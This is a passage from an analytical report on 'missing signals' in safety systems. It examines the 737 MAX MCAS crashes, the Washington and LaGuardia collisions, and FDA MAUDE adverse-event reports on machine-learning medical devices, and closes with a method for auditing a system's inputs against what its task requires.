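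MCAS could act when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It then tilted the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds, which pushed the nose down. If the pilots used the trim switches on their control columns, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after they released the switches, it could start again if the measured angle was still high.

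The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, depending on which of two flight computers was active. MCAS could therefore receive the same angle when the nose really was too high and when the aircraft was climbing normally but the vane in use read 20 degrees too high. It should push the nose down only in the first case. A reading from the other vane would have distinguished the two.

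Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Its left angle-of-attack vane, a recently installed replacement, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS, an automatic trim system, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The reading from its left vane had jumped to almost 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15.

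Both crashes began with a sensor fault, but they also involved a missing signal, because MCAS had no second reading that it could have been programmed to compare with the faulty vane's. The case for a missing signal is stronger for Lion Air than for Ethiopian. An airliner climbing away from a runway cannot have an angle of attack of 75 degrees, so a simple check for impossible values might have rejected the Ethiopian reading without a second vane. Lion Air's constant error of 21 degrees is much harder to catch that way.

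Investigators still disagree about why the angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Ethiopia's final report attributed the failure to an electrical fault, while American and French investigators thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor's vane. The cause hardly matters for the design of MCAS, because the software should have handled either kind of failure.

The pilots also had no alert for when the two vanes disagreed. Boeing had intended the "AOA DISAGREE" alert to work on every MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Neither crashed aircraft had that option.

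The redesigned software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight, because comparing them can show that one vane is wrong but not which one. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column. European regulators wanted a third source for the angle, calculated from other flight data, and Boeing agreed to develop one.

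The records of the MAX also show how a warning can get lost. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad vane. They regained control by switching off the electric trim, as an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had suggested, and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned some of the instrument warnings but not the trim problem or how they had solved it. ASRS would not have captured the missing details, since it collects reports in the United States. It does contain reports from November 2018 in which American crews describe a MAX's nose dropping soon after they engaged the autopilot. MCAS probably wasn't the cause, since it does not operate with the autopilot on, but a reviewer who had searched for "MAX" and "nose down" would have found these reports and could easily have mistaken them for early warnings of MCAS.

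### The Washington midair collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet descending to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), includes an unusually good test of what a missing signal would have changed.

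The jet carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out each aircraft's distance, altitude and rough direction from the reply. It cannot measure direction precisely enough to tell where the other aircraft is heading. TCAS first gives a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with a symbol on a display. If the danger grows, it can give a *resolution advisory*, a command such as "Climb, climb". Airlines train pilots to obey the commands immediately and not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone.

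Newer alerting systems use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position and velocity about once a second, and an aircraft with ADS-B In can receive those broadcasts. The FAA has required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 2020, but not ADS-B In. The jet was broadcasting its position but could not receive broadcasts from other aircraft. Nobody had certified an ADS-B In product for that model, although American Airlines had equipped more than 300 of its Airbus A321s with ADS-B In.

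To find out what difference the missing input made, the NTSB applied the alerting rules from a published standard for ADS-B traffic displays, and those from a tablet app that the helicopter's pilots carried, to the recorded positions of both aircraft. Wagner's (2026) presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, added that ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS, would have given its traffic advisory eight seconds before TCAS did. ACAS Xa uses ADS-B as well as transponder replies.

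| Seconds before collision | Alert | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Airliner, ADS-B display: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" | Simulated |
| 48 | Helicopter, tablet app: traffic ahead, 2 miles, 500 feet above | Simulated |
| 35 | Airliner, ADS-B display: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, two miles" | Simulated |
| About 27 | Airliner, ACAS Xa traffic advisory | Simulated |
| 19 | Airliner, TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | Actual |

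The ADS-B display would have given the jet's crew 40 more seconds of warning and the direction to look. With TCAS, they had to find the symbol on a screen before they could search outside, while turning toward a short runway in gusty wind. FAA guidance puts the time to spot an approaching aircraft, recognize the danger and get out of its way at about 12.5 seconds, which leaves little of the crew's 19 seconds for anything else. Two crews flew the same approach in a simulator for the investigators, and one rated the workload intolerable when the traffic advisory sounded.

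The helicopter's tablets show why it is important to check whether a signal reaches someone who can use it. At least one was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver during the flight, but the crew's helmets could not play its audio. Army pilots told investigators that they usually strapped the tablets to a thigh and did not look at them while flying low over the river. The information may well have been on board 48 seconds before the collision without the crew seeing or hearing it.

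The helicopter was not broadcasting either, and much of the early public anger was about this. Army procedures exempted the flight from using ADS-B Out, but the crew had selected a transponder mode that should have turned it on. Wrong settings, in place since the transponder was installed in 2023, prevented the broadcast. Seven other helicopters in the same battalion had also stopped broadcasting.

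Even so, the NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the collision. The jet could not have received it, and air traffic control was already tracking the helicopter by radar. The broadcast would not have noticeably changed when the controller got an alert. The simulated alerts on the jet did not need it either, because ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with ADS-B In. It would have been very hard to tell from a list of the equipment that only the missing receiver mattered.

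#### The altitude limit on commands

TCAS gave the jet's crew no command to climb because it blocks all commands below 900 feet during a descent. The designers accepted this limit to avoid nuisance alerts, including commands that aircraft waiting on the ground could set off in aircraft coming in to land. Later transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, which makes these false alarms easier to avoid. According to the NTSB, nobody ever adjusted the altitude limit to use this signal.

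MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower limits, running each setup at least 100 times with different errors in the position data. It counted a near collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed commands after five seconds.

- TCAS with commands allowed down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65%.
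- ACAS Xa with the same lower limit reduced it by more than 90%. With its current limit, which is the same as that of TCAS, it would have given no command either.
- A draft version of ACAS X for helicopters, fitted to the Black Hawk, reduced it by more than 50% with no change to the jet.

The TCAS simulation shows that the existing inputs were enough for a considerably better rule, at least in this encounter, so the missing command was partly a design choice. The missing ADS-B data do explain why the first alert came so late and gave so little information. But the simulation covered only one encounter and doesn't show how many unnecessary commands a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches. That is presumably why the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits before requiring them.

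The NTSB had already recommended ADS-B In after earlier midair collisions. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements at that time. On December 7, 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on a bill, the ROTOR Act, that would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already have to carry ADS-B Out (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). The bill would also narrow the military exemption so that routine and proficiency flights no longer qualify (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Both chambers still have to pass it.

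### The fire truck at LaGuardia

At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The truck was leading a group of seven vehicles to an emergency at a terminal, and a controller had cleared it to cross.

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with signals from transponders and other sources. It shows controllers the traffic on the ground and sounds an alarm if it predicts a collision. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes seven vehicles waiting close together on a taxiway. None had a transponder, so the system had to track them by radar alone. Their radar returns kept merging and separating, and the system could not form a reliable track for any of them. The display showed only two targets, and no alarm sounded. Technicians had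 carried out the weekly maintenance the day before.

The missing signal was the identity and exact position of each vehicle. A blurred radar return near the runway could mean seven vehicles standing still, or six standing still and one starting to move. An alarm for every blurred return would not have been workable, because vehicles often wait beside runways while aircraft land.

The same system was tracking the jet well and used that track to switch on red lights at the crossing, which warn traffic on the taxiway to stay off the runway. The truck, which had a controller's permission to cross, drove past them. The truck also carried a tablet that showed nearby aircraft and could warn the crew that they were approaching a runway, but could not predict a collision. The crew therefore had two possible sources of warning that did not depend on a transponder, and it is not yet known why they kept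 going.

#### Would an alarm have come in time?

The NTSB's timeline and the cockpit recording summary in AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) allow a rough answer.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 33 | Red lights at the crossing come on |
| 20 | Controller clears the truck to cross |
| 17 | Truck starts to move |
| 9 to 12 | Controller first tells the truck to stop |
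| 7 | Jet touches down; truck has passed the line where vehicles must wait |
| 4 | Controller tells the truck to stop again |
| 3 | Red lights go off, as designed, just ahead of the jet |
| 2 | Truck enters the runway |

An alarm based on the truck's movement could not have sounded until the truck moved, 17 seconds before impact. The controller noticed the problem without an alarm five to eight seconds after that, so an alarm could have warned him at most that much earlier, minus the time the software needed to recognize the movement. Even a few seconds could still have prevented the collision, because 13 seconds before impact the truck was about 410 feet from the runway and moving at less than 12 mph, with plenty of room to stop.

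But a faster alarm would still have sounded in the tower, and the controller would have had to relay the warning by radio. The truck's turret operator heard "stop stop stop" but did not know whom it was for. By the time he heard the truck's call sign and realized the order was for his crew, the truck had entered the runway.

The controller's spoken clearance is another candidate for the missing signal, because the NTSB does not list it among the inputs to ASDE-X. A system that received the clearance could in principle have raised an alert as soon as the controller gave it, three seconds before the truck moved and while the crew was still listening to the tower. No one has publicly simulated this for LaGuardia, and it would depend on software reliably understanding radio speech.

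Soon after the crash, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said more work was needed to determine whether an alert could have prevented it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

#### What has changed since

The risk was known before the crash. In May 2025 the FAA urged airports with systems like LaGuardia's to put transponders on their vehicles and offered to help pay, but did not require them. The NTSB had not recommended vehicle transponders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, though Homendy said after the crash that they should be standard equipment.

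In late April 2026 the Port Authority, which runs LaGuardia, announced that it would fit trackers to fire trucks and other rescue vehicles at the region's three main airports (Shipkowski, 2026, *Trackers will be added to emergency vehicles at LaGuardia*). In May the FAA committed $16.5 million to equip all of its own airport vehicles, about 1,900 in total (FAA, 2026). It again encouraged airports and airlines to do the same but did not require it, and said that more than 50 airports had expressed interest.

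The FAA is also installing a simpler surveillance system at 220 airports and had reached 100 of them by September, according to *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push* (Walsh, 2026). The displays will help less if vehicles still lack transponders, because a vehicle without one appears only as an unidentified blue diamond.

A different approach is to warn the pilots directly. Honeywell's SURF-A system alerts them in the cockpit when an aircraft is on a collision course on the runway. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October that three Phoenix airports plan to test the system with ground vehicles. A direct warning would remove the delay of going through the tower, but it would not have given the LaGuardia pilots much time, since they were already about 100 feet above the ground when the truck began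 to move.

### What a reconstruction can prove

The Washington simulation is the strongest kind of evidence in these records. The investigators had the actual movements of both aircraft and a published rule for when an alert should sound, so the 59-second figure involves little guesswork. A reviewer can run a similar simulation for other systems if someone has logged the inputs and a trustworthy measurement of the missing signal from outside the system.

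The evidence is weaker about what crews would do after an alert sounds. The NTSB wrote that better information "could have enabled" the jet's crew to act earlier, but it had no way to test whether they would have. Lincoln Laboratory calculated its percentages by assuming that pilots obey every command after five seconds. The jet's crew might have done so, since their airline trained them to, but the pilots at Islamabad received many terrain warnings and still crashed.

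Accident records are of little use for estimating how common a missing signal is. They leave out all the flights on which the same gap did no harm, and a reviewer needs those flights to calculate a rate. ASRS includes some of them, but a rise in reports may only mean that more people have heard of a problem or want protection from a penalty. Some groups hardly report. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) states that Army helicopter crews made little use of safety reporting systems.

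Routine tracking data are much better for measuring how often the dangerous situation arose, which nobody could have learned from the single collision. Using FAA records from January 2018 to February 2025, the NTSB counted 4,067 occasions on which an airplane and a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 on which they came within 500 feet. The counts don't measure how often an ADS-B receiver would have made a difference.

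The records also don't support naming a missing signal as the sole cause. "We rarely, if ever, investigate a major accident where it was one failure," Homendy said at a briefing two days after the LaGuardia crash. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash. For Washington, the NTSB's probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and it includes the system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The NTSB lists the limits of the alerting systems among the contributing factors. Staffing is also in question at LaGuardia, where the FAA wants to dismiss two controllers who went home early on the night of the crash, according to ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026).

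## Missing signals in FDA device reports

When a medical device harms someone in the United States, the manufacturer looks into the event and sends a report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). There is usually no equivalent of an NTSB investigation. The FDA publishes the reports in a public database called Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (*MAUDE*). More than 95% of them come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. MAUDE contains accounts of harm that are hard to find elsewhere, but the company that designed the device usually also chooses the words and codes that describe its failure, and this affects where missing signals turn up.

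### Who reports, and what a report contains

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. They have 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days in certain urgent cases. Hospitals and similar facilities must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Importers have similar duties. Patients, relatives and clinicians can report if they wish.

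FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the dozens of fields in a report. Two are free text. "Event or Problem Description" describes what happened, and the manufacturer can add its own evaluation in "Additional Manufacturer Narrative." Other fields give the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), the reporter's occupation, whether the manufacturer examined the device, and standard codes for what went wrong.

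None of the 40 most common problem codes describes a device that lacked an input it needed. In the FDA's counts for April to August 2026, the code "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" appears 72,988 times, "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" 15,295 times and "Use of Device Problem" 6,989 times. Harm from a missing signal could plausibly be recorded under any of these three codes.

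The FDA is moving device reports into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a new system for all FDA-regulated products. FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* gives July 27, 2026 as the date of the switch. The duty to report stays the same, but older reports may become easier to search. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the new system goes back to 1986, while MAUDE's public search covers only ten years.

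### Why the reports give no rates

Suppose people use a device $N$ times, each use has a probability $p$ of causing a reportable event, and a fraction $r$ of those events leads to a report. The expected number of reports is

$$N \times p \times r.$$

A reviewer wants to know $p$, but MAUDE contains only the product. A rise in reports may reflect wider use or more publicity rather than greater danger, as with the pilots' reports to NASA. The FDA therefore warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. It also warns that a report does not establish the device caused the harm.

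BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of manufacturers' reports in which 22.4% of reports on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk devices. These figures exclude reports with missing or invalid dates.

Some companies also have permission to combine many events in one summary report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a study of these summaries. In 57% of them, the company identified no device or use problem. Another 11% listed only one event when there were more, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

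### The first study of machine-learning devices

Lyell and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. The FDA did not record which devices these were, so the team compiled a list of 508 candidates from earlier catalogs. They searched for reports from January 2015 to October 2021, then checked approval documents and marketing material to confirm that each device used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Two researchers classified every event independently and settled disagreements with a third.

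Patients were harmed in 43 of the events. In 23 of those, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, typically because a scan failed and staff had to repeat it. Two reports described deaths. Another 175 events were hazards that could have hurt someone in other circumstances, and in 11 somebody caught the problem in time.

The researchers then assigned each event to the stage at which the problem arose. They classed 218 events, or 82%, as problems with the data going into the device. Another 28 arose inside the device, mostly as algorithm errors. In 11 events, users entered data or set up the device incorrectly, and in seven they used a device for something its maker had advised against.

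These last two groups make up the 18 "use problems". Ten of the 18 (56%) involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (ratio 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

The reporting rules may explain part of that difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody gets hurt, so the database contains many malfunctions that injured no one. A user's mistake with a working device often doesn't have to be reported if no one is injured. The ratio covers only the events that reached MAUDE, and the true difference in risk could be much smaller.

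#### What the 82% measures

Most of the events behind the 82% were sensor faults, mainly mechanical breakdowns, so the figure does not show that missing signals dominate the failures of medical AI. In 203 of the 218 events, the device failed to capture any data, for example because a scanner would not switch on, a part fell off, or the arm holding the X-ray source moved by itself. In the other 15, the data arrived but were faulty, with cut-off images or visual artifacts.

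The 82% figure also depends heavily on one mammography device, which accounts for 184 of the 266 events. The published breakdown does not show exactly how many of those 184 were input problems, but at least 34 of the 218 input events must have come from other devices. Input problems therefore make up at least 41% of the other devices' 82 events.

More fundamentally, this category is a poor place to look because it includes only events in which an input visibly failed. A device with a missing signal can have perfect inputs, and then nothing in the data will prompt anyone to file the event as an input problem.

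### "Normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack

In five of the seven events in the smallest group, a consumer heart monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm" for a person who was having a heart attack. The monitor records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and its software checks for several kinds of irregular heartbeat. One user had a completely blocked coronary artery and delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. Two others did not delay, and the reports leave it unclear whether the remaining two did.

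The result was probably correct all five times. Sinus rhythm means that the heart's natural pacemaker is setting the beat. The beat can stay regular during a heart attack, even though part of the heart muscle is starved of blood. Hospitals look for heart attacks with a 12-lead ECG, which records the heart's activity from twelve angles, and with blood tests for proteins that damaged muscle releases. The consumer monitor recorded only two of those leads. Neither faces the front of the heart, which this user's blocked artery supplies.

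The manufacturer classed the events as use errors. It pointed out that the label says the monitor does not detect heart attacks, and added in one report that an ECG can show normal sinus rhythm during a heart attack. Both points are correct, but the second also explains how the monitor can miss one.

Whether this counts as a missing signal depends on the task. Imagine two people with identical traces, one healthy and one with a blocked artery. They are a conflicting pair if the task is to tell people whether they need an ambulance, but not if it is to classify heart rhythms, because "normal sinus rhythm" is the right answer for both. Classifying rhythms is the monitor's *intended use*, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which a maker says a system is suitable. Frightened people at home wanted to know whether they needed an ambulance, and one of them wrote that the "device said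 everything was fine with my heart".

A sentence on the screen saying that a normal rhythm does not rule out a heart attack would have been acceptable for both people. So the wording of the result, as well as the missing leads, may have contributed to the harm.

Lyell and colleagues sympathize with the users, who could hardly be expected to think about the difference between rhythm and blood supply while in pain. Experts make similar mistakes. The FDA wrote to healthcare providers about software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries, because it had evidence that some providers might not know what the software was for.

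The study's clearest cases of harm from a missing signal are therefore all in the 3% of events filed as contraindicated use, not in the 82%. In other reports, manufacturers wrote that a device "functioned as designed" or that user error caused an incident. As with accident reports, reports containing such phrases are worth checking for a missing signal.

### Searching the narratives

The coded fields are a poor guide to which reports matter. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports, two of which were coded as deaths. Both concerned users of a blood glucose meter, and the relatives' account did not link the death to the meter in either case. In another report, coded as an injury, a heart analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to one of its human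 analysts. A reviewer who kept only reports coded as deaths or injuries would have included all three and missed every report of a blind spot that was coded as something else.

A search of the free text can work as follows.

1. Write down what the device's output does not establish. The maker's own warnings are the best starting point. "Does not detect heart attacks" names a fact that the heart monitor cannot observe.
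2. Collect reports by brand, company and type of device. Lyell and colleagues found that few reports included the device's approval number, and some consumers named only the company. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) note that MAUDE's web search stops at 500 records, so a large search needs the FDA's downloadable files or its programming interface, openFDA.
3. Keep every event type and problem code, especially those for misuse and for no identified problem.
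4. Search both narratives for the kinds of phrases in the table below.
5. Read the matches and apply the six questions used earlier for crashes, starting with which fact separated this case from a safe one. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer, because it will often be the right one.
6. Combine reports that describe the same event.

| Written by | Phrases to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | "functioned as designed", "no malfunction", "user error", "not intended to" | The company found no fault, so a missing input is still possible |
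| Patient or clinician | "said it was normal", "everything was fine", "no alarm", "never warned" | Somebody relied on the output, or on its absence |
| Either | The missing fact itself, such as "heart attack", "infarction" or "blockage" | The writer may not have noticed that the device could not observe it |

It makes sense to try the search phrases on known cases first, and to change them if they don't find the five heart attack reports.

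Many matches will have nothing to do with missing signals. One user of the glucose meter in Babic's data had loaded expired test strips, which is a clear user error. Medtronic's heart monitors are a more complicated example. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 16 reports that these implanted monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It later told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that some of the other incidents came from problems displaying data. If so, the devices in those incidents had the signal but failed to pass it on.

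A reviewer should also read a random sample of the reports that the search did not match, to estimate how many relevant cases it missed. If a sample of 300 contains none, the true share of relevant cases could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Among a million unmatched reports, that would be 10,000 missed cases.

In 2025, Babic and colleagues thought that analyzing narratives on a large scale was not yet feasible. Language models have since made a first pass through them much more practical. People would still need to check a sample of the model's decisions, and no model can recover a fact the reporter left out.

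### Trying the search on insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a good test because some of its missing signals are easy to identify. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software uses the readings and a record of the insulin already given to control a pump. The software does not observe food or exercise directly, although both change how much insulin a person needs.

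For one person, a unit of insulin might cover 10 grams of carbohydrate or, without food, lower glucose by 50 mg/dL. Their glucose is a steady 120 mg/dL on two evenings. On the first, they are about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and need six units. On the second, they are skipping dinner, and six units would be enough to lower their glucose by 300 mg/dL, which could kill them. The glucose readings and insulin records are identical, so the two evenings are a conflicting pair.

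The meal eventually shows up in the glucose readings, but insulin from a pump takes roughly an hour to reach its peak effect, so a system that waits for glucose to rise will lag behind the meal. It can still give small doses as glucose keeps rising. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much high glucose the person and their doctor will tolerate. Exercise is more dangerous because it can push glucose too low, and although the software can stop the pump, it cannot remove insulin already in the body.

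Most current systems rely on the user to supply the missing signal. People enter their meals, and many systems have a setting for exercise. When a user forgets to do this, the company describes the omission as user error.

Developers of "fully closed-loop" systems want to remove that work. An expert group recently agreed on a definition of such systems that requires a 30-minute test of moderate exercise only for the highest tier, because the goal is still somewhat aspirational, according to HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026). The experts evidently don't expect every system to handle unannounced exercise.

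For the search, a reviewer would combine words for the missing fact ("ate", "snack", "carbs", "gym", "running") with words for the harm ("low", "unconscious", "paramedics", "glucagon") and with the manufacturers' phrases from the earlier table. The matches will probably include accounts like these:

| Account in the narrative | Likely class | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose fell during a run, although the pump had stopped insulin | Missing signal | Whether the user had switched on an exercise setting, and how early |
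| User ate without entering the meal, and glucose rose sharply | Missing signal, probably coded as user error | What the instructions told the user to do |
| User switched on the exercise setting, but the pump kept dosing as usual | Misread signal | The pump's log |
| Sensor showed 110 when a finger-prick test showed 50 | Sensor fault | Which of the two readings was right |
| Pump reported a blocked tube that was not blocked, and stopped insulin | Sensor fault or misread signal | What set off the alarm |

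The last row describes a real problem. Newsroom America, relaying an FDA notice, reported 1,248 serious injuries by October 28, 2026 linked to false blockage alarms on certain Tandem Mobi pumps. Those injuries are unrelated to unannounced meals, but a count of reports that mention insulin pumps and high glucose would include both.

Two reports in Lyell's study also show how the sorting works, although both concern software that recommends insulin doses to hospital staff. In one, a staff member gave the recommended insulin without the carbohydrate that was supposed to go with it, and the patient's glucose fell too low. The researchers classed this as contraindicated use. No extra input would have improved the recommendation, because the omission came afterwards, but a later prompt to confirm that the patient had eaten might have helped. The other report, which was anonymous and which the manufacturer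 could not confirm, alleged that the software lowered glucose too fast and that a patient had died. If the allegation is true, no signal was missing, because the software had the glucose readings and used a bad rule.

Searching MAUDE for insulin-related reports would be a big job. *FDA MAUDE Trends 2020–2025* (Chen, 2026) counts 14.4 million reports over those six years, more than half of them on diabetes devices. No published study seems to have sorted these by whether the software had data on a meal or exercise. Until one does, MAUDE can provide examples of this problem but no estimate of how much harm it causes.

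### What later studies add

Later studies have looked at more devices, and their totals differ a lot. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death), all involving just 36 of the 691 devices studied.

| Source | Devices covered | Events or reports | Period of reports |
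|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 508 | 266 | January 2015 to October 2021 |
| Babic and colleagues | 823 | 943 | 2010 to 2023 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 489 | Up to November 2024 |
| Reuters | 1,357 | At least 1,401 | 2021 to October 2025 |

The method of matching reports to devices probably explains some of the difference. Lin and colleagues matched them by approval number, which Lyell's team had found to be missing from most reports. The 655 devices with no events in Lin's study may therefore include some that people did report. Others may be new or little used. Either way, finding no reports for a device is very weak evidence that it is safe. Other evidence is scarce too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three of the cleared devices had been studied for outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

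The later data in Babic's study also come mostly from a few products, with fewer than five devices accounting for over 98% of the reports. The largest group of reports concerns a system that identifies microbes by comparing a sample's chemical profile with a library of profiles of known species. Many of its errors seem to come from gaps in the library. If a species is absent from the library but has a distinctive profile, the measurement contains enough information to identify it, and the cause of the error is unfamiliar conditions. A signal is missing only if two species give the same profile and need different treatment. The reports rarely contain enough detail to distinguish these two cases.

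The missing fields are often the ones that would help most. In Babic's sample, every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For devices in general, about 22% of reports lacked the date and about 13% lacked the occupation. MAUDE therefore often lacks the information a reviewer would need to check whether a device fails in certain settings or with untrained users.

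Babic and colleagues also point out that some failures can't be seen in any single case. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device greatly overestimates the risk overall, but no individual result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Errors that are larger for one group of patients, such as pulse oximeter errors on darker skin, are similarly hard to find from individual reports.

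Some evidence suggests that reports of misuse deserve more attention than they get. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from European regulators for 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 (39%) had been recalled, compared with 31 (4%) of the other 872. After adjustment for other characteristics, a usage problem was associated with about 3.3 times the risk of recall at any given time. Missing information about clinical studies was associated with about 1.4 times the risk.

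Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71 for usage problems and from 0.84 to 3.52 for missing study information, so both are consistent with no association. The data also show only whether a device had ever had a usage problem, so some of the reports may have come after the recall. The result is a good reason to read reports of misuse carefully, but it doesn't show that missing signals caused the misuse or the recalls.

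### TruDi, a case the database cannot settle

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its distributor, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device, which had been on the market for about three years. According to Reuters, the FDA had by then received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, and it has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of those reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of an instrument. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

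Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It also said that no credible evidence links the injuries to the system or its AI.

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, so the product $N \times p \times r$ in the earlier formula grew roughly ninefold. A more dangerous device would explain that, but so would nine times as many operations, or three times as many operations with three times as much reporting. MAUDE has no count of operations, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Integra is therefore right that the reports do not prove the device caused the harm, but they do not rule it out either.

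Even if TruDi did mislead the surgeons, the AI may not have been responsible. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. Most of the alleged errors concern the instrument's position, which the system determines by tracking. A sensor fault in the tracking hardware may have produced a wrong position, or the software may have aligned a correct position badly with the patient's scan.

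A signal could also have been missing. Surgical navigation systems commonly display instruments on a scan taken before the operation, and that scan cannot show tissue the surgeon has since moved or removed. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that happened here.

Better records could narrow this down. With the number of operations before and after the 2021 update, investigators could properly compare rates, and they could check logs to see whether the surgeon was using the AI features at the time. For the patients with damaged arteries, they could compare the instrument positions that TruDi recorded with the site of the injury on a later scan. If the recorded positions were far from the injury, the tracking or the alignment was wrong. If they matched, the surgeon had an accurate position, and investigators would next look at what the display left out.

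## Listing what the task requires and comparing it with the inputs

In the TruDi case, questions about what the display left out arose only after patients had suffered strokes. A reviewer can look for such omissions before release by reading the design documents and talking with people who already do the job. This *desk audit* has four steps, which the Waymo cat case can illustrate.

1. Name the harms, and the decisions that could cause them. A driverless car can crush someone by pulling away from the curb.
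2. For each decision, list the facts that would change the right action. One is whether anything alive is under the car.
3. Trace each fact to the decision. Does anything measure it, directly or by a proxy? How old is the measurement when it arrives, and does it reach the component that decides? Waymo's cars had no sensor for the space under the floor.
4. Write a conflicting pair for every gap. Here the pair is a parked car with a cat under it and one without.

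The decisions should include those that people make with the system's output, such as whether to call an ambulance after reading the consumer heart monitor.

It helps to list the facts the task requires before looking at the system's inputs. Someone who starts from a hospital database will tend to list the fields already in it, and the comparison will then show nothing missing. A fact belongs on the list if changing it alone would change which actions are acceptable.

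Writing out the pairs also lets the reviewer cross off facts that turn out to be harmless to miss.

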